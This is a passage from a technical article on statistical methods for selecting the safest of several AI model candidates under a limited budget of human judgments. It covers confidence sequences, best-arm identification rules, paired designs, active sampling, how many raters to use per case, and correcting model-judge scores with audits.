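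Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, trace confidence sequences to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins and derive a simple one from Ville's inequality. For a pass rate, the two-sided version extends

ln(2/δ)/(λt) + λ/8

on either side of the observed rate, where the team chooses λ in advance. With δ = 5% and λ = 0.54, which gives the narrowest interval at 100 judgments, it extends 34 percentage points each way after 25 judgments, 14 after 100 and 8.5 after 400. An ordinary interval for a pass rate near 50% extends about 10 points after 100 judgments and 5 after 400. The simple sequence never gets narrower than λ/8, or about 7 points each way. Howard and Ramdas's main results replace it with curved limits whose width shrinks to zero, almost as fast as an ordinary interval's.

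### Stopping once the best candidate is clear

LUCB, short for "lower and upper confidence bounds", is a rule that Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2012. It uses intervals like these to decide both what to judge next and when to stop:

1. Judge every candidate once and compute an interval for each.
2. Find the leader, which has the highest average, and its strongest rival, the other candidate whose interval reaches highest.
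3. Judge both of them again and update their intervals.
4. Stop when the leader's interval lies wholly above the rival's. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The team makes the intervals wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain the true qualities. If they do, the leader at the end must be the best candidate. A rival can have a high upper bound because its average is high or because it has had few judgments, so LUCB doesn't abandon a candidate after a few unlucky grades. If near-best is good enough, the team can stop when the leader's and the rival's intervals overlap by less than some tolerance, which prevents an endless trial between two equal candidates. PP-LUCB is a variant that also uses scores from a model judge.

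However, the original intervals are so wide that LUCB would need roughly 120,000 judgments at δ = 5% in the level problem (one pass rate of 50% and fifteen of 40%). If the money runs out first, the team can still choose the leader, but it can't claim at most a 5% chance of error.

Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann found how much room there is for improvement in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016). Any rule that errs with probability at most δ, whatever the true qualities are, must collect enough evidence to rule out every set of qualities in which another candidate would be best. Let ωᵢ be candidate i's share of the judgments, μᵢ its true quality and λᵢ its quality in such an alternative set. Let d(μᵢ, λᵢ) be the average growth in log wealth from one judgment for a gambler who bets on μᵢ against λᵢ. (For 60% against 50%, this is the 0.0201 from above.) One judgment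 then provides, on average, Σ ωᵢ d(μᵢ, λᵢ) of evidence against the alternative. The best split makes this sum as large as possible for the alternative that is hardest to rule out. If 1/T* is the value it achieves, the average number of judgments must be at least

T* × (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ).

At δ = 5%, the factor after T* is 2.65. For three problems from the earlier sections, this gives:

| Problem with 16 candidates | Fewest judgments on average, for any rule |
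|---|---|
| Pass rates of 90%, 85% and fourteen of 60% | 1,000 |
| Pass rates of 50% and fifteen of 40% | 3,100 |
| Harm rates of 8% and fifteen of 10% | 25,000 |

So a 5% guarantee might be affordable in the first problem, but no rule can provide one with 1,600 judgments in the other two.

*Track-and-Stop*, Garivier and Kaufmann's rule, is designed to reach this lower bound. Like optimal computing budget allocation, it calculates the ideal shares from the current estimates. After each judgment, it updates both and picks the candidate furthest behind its share, subject to a minimum number of judgments for every candidate. It stops when the hypothesis that the leader is best fits the data much better than any hypothesis in which a rival is at least as good. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that the average number of judgments approaches the bound as δ approaches zero. Later researchers have adapted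 the rule to comparisons.

The proof of optimality applies when δ is extremely small, so it is a poor guide for a safety team using δ = 5%. For pass-or-fail judgments, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that the rule is safe if the log of the evidence ratio has to exceed ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), where t is the number of judgments so far and K is the number of candidates. This threshold is the sum of ln(1/δ), which is only 3.0 at δ = 5%, and ln(2t(K − 1)), which is about 13 in the level problem. Even with ideal shares from the start, Track-and-Stop would need about 19,000 judgments there, six times the lower bound. If δ were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, ln(1/δ) would be 230 and the other term would add only about 7%.

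Garivier and Kaufmann also suggested a lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), which would reduce the 19,000 to about 6,000, but they didn't prove that it keeps the error below δ. Kaufmann and Wouter Koolen later proved this for thresholds that grow about as slowly with t but have larger constants.

### Sequential tests of language models

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) used stored answers to about 14,400 benchmark questions from 206 vision-language models, which take both images and text. It applied a group-sequential test to 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, stopping each comparison when the difference became significant. When the models were more than 2 points apart, the test usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used the whole benchmark without reaching a decision, as did about 24% of all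 pairs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, likewise concludes that savings depend on difficulty and that models with similar scores may need almost the full set.

Arviv and colleagues report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. But their test could use up to 12 times as many questions on a hard pair, so this doesn't show that sequential testing separates more pairs with the same number of questions. They also didn't correct for making many comparisons. In another experiment, they dropped models that scored clearly below 60 points and stopped testing the others once their scores were known to within 2 points, which took 30% of the full number of questions.

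Betting tests have produced similar savings. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compared larger and smaller versions of two old models, GPT-Neo and GPT-2, on ten groups of sentence-completion questions. The larger GPT-Neo was 22.8 points more accurate than the smaller one, and the test needed 79.5% fewer questions than the full set to show that the larger version was better in at least one group. For GPT-2, the difference was 9 points and the test needed 54.7% fewer questions.

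Measuring one model's score precisely takes many more labels. *CELEUS* (2026) introduces a method that builds a confidence sequence for a model's error rate and stops when the interval is 5 points wide. On three benchmarks, this took between 3,156 and 5,840 labelled questions per model, even with help from a smaller model's predictions. A standard betting method without those predictions took between 6,889 and 15,336. Even 3,156 labels is almost twice as many as the team in the running example can collect for all 16 candidates.

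*CELEUS* also tested Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups questions as it goes and uses the same answers to form the groups and compute the interval. In a synthetic test, its nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the betting methods.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether choosing the most informative questions shortens a trial. Using 500 questions with simulated answers, they compared several adaptive rules with picking questions at random. No rule was best in every setting, and random picking was often competitive. If a rule rarely picks a question, the answer to that question must carry a large weight to keep the estimate unbiased. The gambler then has to bet less, because one answer could wipe out all of the gambler's wealth. Hsu and Shekhar checked only a few hundred possible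 values of the score rather than all of them, and they warn that this shortcut isn't valid in general.

### Auditing for weak spots

Sometimes the team wants to know whether its chosen candidate fails badly on some kind of input, even if its average is good. Testers usually look for such failures by trying a few cases and following up on whatever looks suspicious. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show how betting can turn this kind of search into a valid test. The hypothesis is that the system reaches a target accuracy, say 85%, on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. Before each judgment, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will do worse than the target. If the hypothesis is true, the auditor's wealth won't grow on average, however they choose the subgroups,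 so they can stop and declare a failure once their wealth reaches 20.

Suppose the auditor uses Wald's ratio to bet on 60% accuracy against the target of 85%. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If the subgroup's accuracy really is 60%, the wealth takes about 16 judgments to reach 20.

Zhou and colleagues simulated such failures on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, by making a system less accurate in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could find it in as few as 15 to 25 judgments. An adaptive auditor, which used earlier results to choose where to look, needed more than that but did much better than plans that fixed the sampling in advance. The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human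 annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

A second bet tests the opposite hypothesis, that the auditor will find a failing subgroup within a set number of judgments and keep sampling from failing subgroups after that. If this bet reaches 20, the system has passed the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully decide that a system has passed before the auditor has used the allotted judgments. A pass also depends on how good the auditor is. In the GPQA simulations, systems with a weakness often passed audits that used the fixed plans, because those plans rarely sampled the weak subgroup.

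### How the cases must be drawn

The betting argument requires that, if the hypothesis is true, the next bet isn't favourable given everything the team has seen so far. The team can use earlier results to choose the next kind of case, but it must draw the case itself at random. If a researcher reads both outputs first and sends only the interesting pairs to the judges, the wealth may grow when the candidate is no better than even. Zhou and colleagues say that when an auditor writes test cases or has a language model generate them, the result applies to cases from that source, which may differ from what real users send.

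Results also need correcting when the test's mix of cases differs from real use. Suppose 1% of real prompts are jailbreak attempts, but the team makes them half of its test. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) describes the standard correction, which multiplies each result by the case type's real share divided by its share of the test. An ordinary prompt then counts 1.98 times and a jailbreak attempt 0.02 times. If the team wants a separate guarantee for each of J equally common types, Hait calculates that the interval for the overall result becomes at least √J times as wide, so the number of judgments needed grows about in proportion to J.

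Related cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten questions about the same conversation may all go the same way for the same reason, so a gambler who bets on each one can get rich through one piece of luck. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models understand price charts, has this problem with questions drawn from the same stretch of market data. Shuffling the questions doesn't make them independent, as the paper notes, so its valid test places one bet on each stretch. It also counts a tie as half a win, which leaves the gambler's wealth unchanged in a test of "no better than even".

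The candidate must also stay the same throughout the trial. If a provider updates the underlying model halfway through, the early and late judgments apply to different models. The error guarantee covers only the win rate according to these judges. If they consistently prefer longer answers, a candidate that writes longer answers will reach a wealth of 20 even if its answers are no safer.

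## Which test cases deserve a human judgment, and from how many raters?

Halving, Track-and-Stop and similar rules determine which candidate gets the next judgment, usually on the assumption that the judge sees a random output from that candidate. But the team can also choose the *test cases* (the prompts or conversations that the candidates answer) and how many people judge each output.

### Giving every candidate the same cases

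In a *paired design*, every candidate answers the same cases, and the team compares the results case by case. Some prompts cause trouble for almost any model, so a candidate that happens to get more of them than the others looks worse than it is. When all the candidates answer the same prompts, these differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

With separate random cases, telling a harm rate of 10% from one of 8% took about 3,200 judgments of each candidate. Suppose instead that both candidates answer the same cases, and that on 6% of them exactly one of the two outputs is harmful. For the gap to be two points, the first candidate must be the harmful one on 4% of cases and the second on 2%. The difference on a single case is 1, −1 or 0, and its variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596. With this value as V, the earlier formula gives

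n = 7.85 × 0.0596 / 0.02² ≈ 1,170 cases.

Each case needs two judgments, for a total of 2,340 instead of about 6,400. If the two candidates' failures were unrelated, they would differ on 16.4% of cases, and pairing would not reduce the number of judgments.

The usual test for such data, McNemar's test, ignores every case on which the two candidates got the same result. Their results would differ on about 70 of 1,170 cases. If the first candidate does worse on 47 of those 70, the p-value is about 0.006, because a fair coin would rarely give such an uneven result. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) compares five language models with this test and corrects for testing every pair.

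Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was close to that of a single model's score, or about half of what it would be if the two models answered separate questions. By this rule of thumb, the team would need about 1,770 cases instead of 1,170. Wang expects larger savings when the models are similar, as variants of one model usually are.

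Much of the remaining noise comes from the models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers to each problem cut the smallest significant difference in a paired test from 8 points to between 2 and 4. But software checks those answers with almost no human effort. When people do the judging, a second answer to an old prompt takes as much effort to judge as an answer to a new one, and the new prompt also reduces the noise from the choice of cases.

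In the running example, 1,600 judgments cover 100 cases shared by all 16 candidates. If 15 candidates have a harm rate of 10%, one has 8%, and any two differ on about 6% of cases, dividing the judgments equally identifies the best candidate about 30% of the time, compared with 17% when each candidate gets separate cases. Elimination rules can also use pairing if all remaining candidates get the same new cases in each round. If one person judges all the outputs for a case, that person's strictness also cancels out when the candidates are compared.

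### Cases on which the candidates disagree

If all the candidates give the same answer to a case, judging it can't change their ranking. *Disagreement sampling* therefore collects human judgments only on cases where their answers differ.

Ao and colleagues tested it on 385 customer queries from BANKING77, a dataset in which each query has one correct label out of 77, such as a lost card. Two language models, each with two different prompts, made four configurations with accuracies of 86.0%, 86.8%, 94.8% and 91.4%. All four gave the same answer to 338 of the queries. The researchers hid the correct labels and bought them one at a time until they could say, with 95% confidence, that the chosen configuration's accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. They repeated this 400 times for each of three sampling rules:

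| Rule | Average number of labels | Total cost, in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: any of the 385 queries | 222.1 | 237.5 |
| Disagreement: only the 47 disputed queries | 27.7 | 43.1 |
| Adaptive: the most useful groups of disputed queries | 24.0 | 39.4 |

The total includes 15.4 units for generating the outputs. Every run ended with a configuration within the tolerance.

On average, 222 labels chosen at random include about 27 on disputed queries, almost exactly the number that disagreement sampling collected. The saving therefore comes from skipping the other 195 labels, which are on undisputed queries. The adaptive rule, which also used the configurations' confidence scores, saved only another 9% of the cost.

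The 95% confidence applies only to these 385 queries. As an estimate for a larger stream of queries, the best configuration's lead of 3.4 points could have a standard error of up to 1.8 points, even with every label collected. Disagreement sampling also doesn't measure how good the winner is. If all 16 of a safety team's candidates comply with the same jailbreak, the method would never send that case to a rater.

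This saving requires one label that scores every output. Once a person has said what a customer wanted, software can mark all four answers. A grade, however, applies to only one output. If a judge gives one candidate's reply to a distressed user a 4, the other 15 replies remain ungraded, so the case needs 16 judgments instead of one. Free-text replies are also rarely identical, so the team can't tell in advance which cases would leave the ranking unchanged. Comparisons have the same limitation as grades, since each covers only two outputs. When Ao and colleagues worked with human comparisons of chatbot answers, using a model judge's scores to choose what to buy next reduced the cost by only 3%.

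Some safety questions do allow a shared label. If the team wants candidates to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, one judgment of whether a request is harmful scores all 16, provided that software can reliably tell a refusal from an answer. The 1,600 judgments would then cover 1,600 requests instead of 100, and the team could skip any request that all the candidates refused or all answered.

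Test cases that get identical answers can still need labels if the measure of quality depends on more than the answers. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studies classifiers that may decline to answer when their confidence is low. An error counts for more if the classifier was confident, so two classifiers with identical predictions can have different scores. In ten experiments with image classifiers, finding exactly which way of scoring confidence was best took 68–91% of the 10,000 labels.

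### Choosing the most informative case

Disagreement between two candidates that are far behind doesn't help the team choose a winner. *Expected information gain* takes this into account by starting from the probability pᵢ that each candidate is the best. The team's uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 4 bits if 16 candidates are equally likely to be the best and zero if the winner is certain. The expected information gain of a case is the current entropy minus the average entropy after its label arrives.

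Suppose the 16 candidates are equally likely to be the best, each case has a yes-or-no label, and the best candidate matches the label 90% of the time. Labeling a case that splits the candidates eight to eight yields an expected 0.53 bits of information about which is best, compared with 0.14 bits for a 15-to-one split and none for a unanimous case. As evidence accumulates, a few candidates become the likely best, and the cases that divide them become the most valuable to label.

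*Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM Selector, a method built on this idea. To label a case, a judge compares every candidate's answer with that of a baseline model. LLM Selector forecasts the label for each unlabelled case using simple statistics of word sequences, which favour answers that resemble the other candidates' answers. It then picks the case with the lowest expected entropy.

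The researchers tested LLM Selector with 151 models on six benchmarks, against five alternatives: random choice, the cases with the most predicted draws, those with the most predictable results, those with the least predictable results, and an information rule based on the Bradley-Terry model. They counted the labels each method needed to find the best model in every trial. LLM Selector needed 58% fewer than the best alternative on Arena-Hard, 50% fewer on MediQA and 40% fewer on MT-Bench, but about the same number on the other three benchmarks. When a win rate within one point of the best was good enough, the largest reduction was 59.62%, again on Arena-Hard, but LLM Selector needed 7% more labels than the best alternative on AlpacaEval.

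These savings may not carry over to human judgments. Model judges supplied all the labels, and the researchers counted each case as one label, however many comparisons it contained. Comparing 15 candidates against a baseline takes 15 judgments per case, so 1,600 judgments cover only about 106 cases.

The same group's next method, SELECT-LLM, is for cases with a reference answer, such as a correct solution or a human-written summary. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, simplified expected information gain to a rule that picks the case q with the smallest value of

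Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ s(fⱼ(q), fₖ(q)),

where fⱼ(q) is candidate j's answer and s measures how similar two answers are. This is the average similarity between the answers of two candidates drawn according to their current chances of being the best. When the reference answer r arrives, the rule multiplies each pⱼ by exp(s(r, fⱼ(q))/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant τ determines how strongly one case affects the probabilities.

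On 23 datasets with 156 models, SELECT-LLM always found the best model with fewer labels than the strongest of five alternatives. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian-English translation to 81.8% on a summarization dataset. The strongest alternative was usually *Min Agreement*, which picks the cases where the models agree least, without weighting the models by how likely each is to be the best.

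However, these savings were measured at the point where a method never chose wrongly in 1,000 trials. A team with few judgments has to stop much earlier, where the results are less consistent. On six datasets, Min Agreement was ahead at first, for up to 16% of the budget. SELECT-LLM also made some large early mistakes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At the budget where it found the best model in 70% of trials, 5% of its choices scored at least 14.4% below the best. With the same number of labels, that gap was between 2.0% and 2.6% for every alternative.

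SELECT-LLM has no stopping rule or proven error rate, and the researchers didn't test it with human preferences or noisy judges. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) introduces a related method for cases that arrive in a stream. The method saved up to 69% of labels on arithmetic problems but less than 1% on grammar correction. Yauney and colleagues, cited in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), found that ranking two similar models consistently takes so many questions that random ones work about as well as selected ones.

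### Sampling uncertain cases and reweighting

If the team also wants to know the winner's harm rate, it can't just average the results from cases it chose for being difficult. Even a slight preference for certain cases can bias the average. In an example from *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, the correlation between a chatbot response's being in the sample and its user rating was only 0.029, but when the sample is 5% of the responses, this moves the average by about 0.13 standard deviations. The bias persisted in larger samples, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

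Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, showed how to favour uncertain cases without this bias. For each case i, a model makes a prediction fᵢ of the judgment Yᵢ. The team buys the judgment with a known probability πᵢ, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. The estimate of the average is

(1/n) Σ [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ],

where n is the number of cases and ξᵢ is 1 if the team bought judgment i and 0 otherwise. Suppose a type of case has a one-in-ten chance of selection. Each judgment of such a case then counts ten times, for itself and on average nine that the team didn't buy. This makes the estimate unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as every case has some chance of selection. (The same correction works when a team audits a model judge selectively.) In experiments with survey, census and protein data, the method saved up to 80% or more of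 the labels that a conventional estimate needed.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail results, the variance of the estimate is smallest when the chance of picking a case is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the case's probability of success. Suppose 80% of the prompts have a 1% chance of producing a harmful output and the other 20% have a 46% chance, for an overall harm rate of 10%. The rule picks each risky prompt five times as often as each safe one, so 56% of the judgments go to risky prompts. If the predicted probabilities are right, 100 judgments chosen this way are as informative as 280 random ones without predictions. With the same predictions but randomly chosen prompts, 100 judgments would be as informative as 156 random ones without predictions.

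Wu and colleagues predicted each question's difficulty from the results of about 2,200 earlier models, then evaluated 2,200 newer ones. With complete records for the earlier models, they needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as random sampling to reach the same precision. On a benchmark with no such records, they transferred information from another benchmark, which increased the effective sample size by at most 32%. They expect no gain when there is no useful information about the questions. A safety team with newly written prompts may be in that position unless a model judge can provide predictions.

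Bad predictions can also make the estimate worse, because a surprising result from a rarely chosen prompt gets a huge weight. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call the original method brittle when its uncertainty scores are noisy, and instead learn from data how much to rely on them. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) blends targeted and uniform sampling, relying less on the scores when they are poor. Wu and colleagues also mix in some uniform sampling, typically 5%, which caps any result's weight at 20 times what it would be under uniform sampling.

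These methods estimate one candidate's average. To choose between two candidates, the team should favour cases where the *difference* between their results is hard to predict. A prompt on which each has a 50% chance of failing is of little use if they nearly always pass or fail together.

### How many raters for each case

Suppose the team wants an average grade from n cases with m raters each. Let σ_c² be the variance of the true grades across cases and σ_r² the variance of different raters' grades for the same output. If raters' errors are independent, the variance of the average is

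σ_c²/n + σ_r²/(nm).

More raters reduce only the second term, while more cases reduce both. If preparing a case costs c_c and each rating costs c_r, a budget B pays for n = B/(c_c + m c_r) cases. Substituting this for n gives a variance of

(1/B) × (c_c + m c_r) × (σ_c² + σ_r²/m).

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m: m c_r σ_c², which grows with m, and c_c σ_r²/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of raters is

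m = √((c_c/c_r) × (σ_r²/σ_c²)).

Extra raters are therefore worthwhile if cases are expensive or raters disagree a lot. Suppose an expert writes each simulated crisis conversation for $20 and a grade costs $5. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, at most 30% of the variation in psychiatrists' grades came from the responses, so the rater variance was at least 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times the case variance. At 30%, the formula gives √(4 × 2.3), or about three raters. An $8,000 budget then pays for about 229 cases with three raters each instead of 320 cases with one, which lowers the variance of the average by 25%. Ten raters per case would be slightly worse than one. If only 9% of the variation came from the responses, the study's lowest figure, the best number would be about six.

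In the running example, however, 16 candidates share each case, so one rater costs 16 × $5 = $80 per case. With the same variances, the formula gives 0.8, which in practice means one rater. A paired design should use the variances of the differences between candidates' grades. Pairing removes the case difficulty that the candidates share, so the ratio of rater to case variance may be higher, but even a ratio of 10 gives only 1.6 raters. The team can estimate the ratio by having a second person grade a small random share of the outputs.

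If existing prompts cost almost nothing, the best number of raters under the formula is always one. Dorner and Hardt (2024) similarly proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for finding the better of two pass-or-fail classifiers, it is better to label more cases once each than to take a majority vote on fewer. The earlier example with judges who are wrong 13% of the time shows why. With one judge per output, telling 10% from 8% takes about 11,300 judgments of each candidate. A majority vote of three lowers the error rate to 4.6% and the number of cases to 5,300, but takes 15,900 judgments. Likewise, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

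In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated comparisons of two models, using datasets on topics such as toxicity and chatbot safety, to find the smallest number of ratings that gave a reproducible result. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough for at least one measure of quality, but the best design almost always had more than ten raters per case. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that even more raters can be necessary once the simulation accounts for each rater's habits across cases. For one measure, the best number of raters per case rose from 40 to 100 on a dataset of chatbot conversations.

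The difference probably depends on what the team wants to measure. The formula is for an average grade, which one rating per case estimates without bias. Pandita and colleagues also used measures that depend on the whole distribution of responses to each case, and found that these benefit most from extra raters. If 55% of people find one comment toxic and 95% find another toxic, a majority vote labels both toxic, and one rating of each can't distinguish them. A team should usually have more cases rated if it wants the candidate with the best average grade, but it needs many raters per case, and therefore fewer cases, if it wants to avoid outputs that a minority of users would find harmful.

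## Can a model judge do most of the judging?

At Ao and colleagues' example prices, the $320 that buys 1,600 human judgments would buy 32,000 scores from a model judge, or 2,000 for each of the 16 candidates. With that many scores, the results would depend much less on which outputs happened to be judged, but the judge's systematic errors wouldn't average out.

A model judge can lead a team to the wrong candidate when its bias differs between candidates. Suppose the judge flags 10% of harmless outputs by mistake. Candidate A's outputs are harmful 8% of the time, and the judge catches 70% of the harmful ones. Candidate B's outputs are harmful 10% of the time, but their tone is politer, so the judge catches only 50% of the harmful ones. The judge then flags 14.8% of A's outputs and 14.0% of B's. B looks safer, and collecting more scores only makes the team more confident in the wrong candidate.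 If the judge caught 70% of B's harmful outputs too, it would flag 16.0% of B's outputs, and A would correctly look safer.

### What scores alone can't settle

Ao and colleagues prove that no number of scores solves this problem. Their proof compares two situations. In both, the judge gives each of two candidates, A and B, a score of 0 half the time and 1 half the time. In the first situation, A's outputs are worth 0.2 when the judge scores them 0 and 1.0 when it scores them 1, so A's average quality is 0.6. B's outputs are worth 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.4. In the second situation, these values are swapped between A and B. Since the scores follow the same pattern in both situations, a rule that uses only scores picks A equally often in both, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

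This proof allows any amount of bias. If the team knew that the judge's average error was at most one percentage point for every candidate, scores alone could settle gaps of more than two points. But a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee an error that small. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of a candidate's outputs can still be biased by 15 points in either direction. With no other information, its scores could settle only gaps of more than 30 points.

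They also describe a judge that ranks candidates exactly backwards. Suppose a model writes the answer key for a yes-or-no test, and every candidate correctly answers all the questions the model got right, plus some that it got wrong. Candidates lose a point for each correct answer that the key marks wrong, so the best candidate gets the lowest score.

### Correcting the scores with audits

A team might use the judge's scores to pick the most interesting outputs for people to audit, then average the human verdicts. The second part of Ao and colleagues' theorem shows that this average can be wrong even with unlimited audits.

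In their example, the judge's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. People audit every output that scores above 0.5 and, say, 10% of the rest. Candidate 1's outputs are worth exactly what the judge scores them, an average of 0.5. Candidate 2's are worth 1 if the score is 0.5 or lower and 1 minus the score otherwise, an average of 0.625. But the average of the audited outputs approaches 0.70 for candidate 1 and 0.32 for candidate 2. Candidate 2 looks worse because it does well on low-scoring outputs, which are half of all outputs but only one in 11 of the audited ones.

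The remedy is the correction that Zrnic and Candès used for uncertain cases, with the judge's score F as the prediction. If Y is the human verdict and π is the probability of an audit, the corrected score is F + (Y − F)/π after an audit and F without one. The added term averages Y − F, so the corrected score averages Y. For example, if the judge gives 0.3 to an output that people would score 1, and people audit such outputs 10% of the time, the corrected score is 7.3 after an audit and 0.3 without one. The average is 0.1 × 7.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.

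Statisticians call dividing by π *inverse-propensity weighting*. Correcting many model predictions with a few true labels is called *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The team has to record π for every output. The decision to audit can depend on the output and its score, but not on anything that reveals the human verdict. Ao and colleagues recommend a minimum audit rate within each type of case, such as each language or risk level, because the overall rate can be adequate even when nobody checks one of the types.

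The correction saves more human judgments when the judge is wrong less often. Suppose a candidate passes half the time, the judge disagrees with people on 15% of its outputs, and people audit a random 10%. The variance of a corrected score is 0.25 + 9 × 0.15 = 1.6, compared with 0.25 for a human judgment. Ten scored outputs, including one audited output, are as informative as about 1.56 human judgments. If the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, the team can raise this to about 1.8 by replacing F with a prediction fitted to earlier audits, which relies less on a weak judge.

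At $0.20 per audit and $0.01 per score, the ten scores add 50% to the cost of the audit, which nearly cancels the gain. If an expert judgment costs $5, the ten scores add only 2%.

For estimating a candidate's average, audits are most useful where the judge's errors are largest, so one common rule sets the audit probability in proportion to the typical size of the error. But this rule may not be the best way to find the winner. Ao and colleagues tested it on human comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. It cost 36% more than a rule that ignored the judge and bought the human comparisons that would best separate the leading models.

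### PP-LUCB and the price of its guarantee

PP-LUCB ("prediction-powered" LUCB) works like LUCB, sampling the leader and its strongest rival until their intervals no longer overlap, but it uses corrected scores. Each time it samples a candidate, the model judge scores a new output. PP-LUCB then requests an audit with a probability that can depend on the score but can't be below a fixed minimum, such as 10%. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it also samples every candidate, so that it never stops sampling any of them completely.

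Ao and colleagues prove that PP-LUCB eventually stops if a single candidate is best, and that it chooses wrongly with probability at most δ, however the judge's bias varies. The guarantee also holds when audits come back late, but the intervals must be wider while any are pending. With a minimum audit probability of 10% and 1,000 scored outputs, each pending audit widens the interval by 0.01 on either side, so 100 pending audits make it useless.

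Even without delays, the intervals are very wide. An audited error can be as large as 1 in either direction, and dividing it by 0.1 makes it as large as 10. The interval allows for the worst case, a variance of 100, although the variance is only about 1.5 in the example with 15% disagreement. With 16 candidates and δ = 5%, one candidate's interval takes about 1.3 million scored outputs to narrow to 0.05 on either side. At least one in ten of those outputs needs an audit on average, or about 130,000 human judgments. If people judged every output, the same kind of interval would reach that width after only about 3,100 judgments.

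Ao and colleagues tested PP-LUCB on four simulated candidates with average qualities of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. The minimum audit probability was 5%. None of 1,000 runs had stopped by round 2,000, when the average interval was still about 11 units wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of candidate was improving, though, and at round 2,000 the leader was on average only 0.013 worse than the best candidate. A team with a fixed budget could therefore use the corrected averages without waiting for PP-LUCB to stop, but it would lose the 5% guarantee. Betting intervals, which adapt to the variance in the data, should need far fewer audits.

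An earlier version of the paper, which Ao and colleagues released in March 2026, was more encouraging. It reported that PP-LUCB found the best model in all 40 trials on support tickets and cut the cost of audits by about 90%. The main text of the November version doesn't repeat this result.

### One human label for several candidates

The November version focuses on cases where one human label scores every candidate's output, as in the BANKING77 experiment. The team uses that version's *joint allocation* rule to choose which candidates to run on a case and then, after seeing their outputs and scores, whether to buy the label. The team first has to list a finite number of complete hypotheses about how the candidates and the judge behave, one of which must be true. The rule calculates the cheapest mix of runs and labels that would rule out every hypothesis with a different winner.

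Ao and colleagues compared it with three simpler rules on three simulated candidates with pass rates of 60%, 57% and 54%. Each of the three hypotheses had a different winner. Running one candidate cost 1 unit and a label cost 10. The candidates' results were independent in some simulations and correlated in others, where the candidates tended to pass and fail on the same cases.

| Rule | Cost, independent results | Labels | Cost, correlated results | Labels |
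|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint allocation | 4,585 | 373 | 2,287 | 147 |
| One candidate per case | 5,145 | 434 | 5,176 | 437 |
| Audit rate set before seeing outputs | 5,312 | 468 | 2,517 | 192 |
| All candidates on every case | 4,316 | 279 | 2,245 | 145 |

Each rule chose the wrong candidate in 3–5% of runs. Joint allocation cost 11% less than running one candidate per case when results were independent, and 56% less when they were correlated. Most of the 56% saving comes from pairing candidates on the same cases. The simplest shared design, which runs all the candidates on every case, cost slightly less than joint allocation in both tests. Joint allocation is optimal only as the allowed chance of error approaches zero.

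Getting by with so few human judgments depends on having the right hypotheses. One test shifted some of the true probabilities by 0.025 without changing any candidate's average, and joint allocation then chose the wrong candidate in 433 of 1,000 runs.

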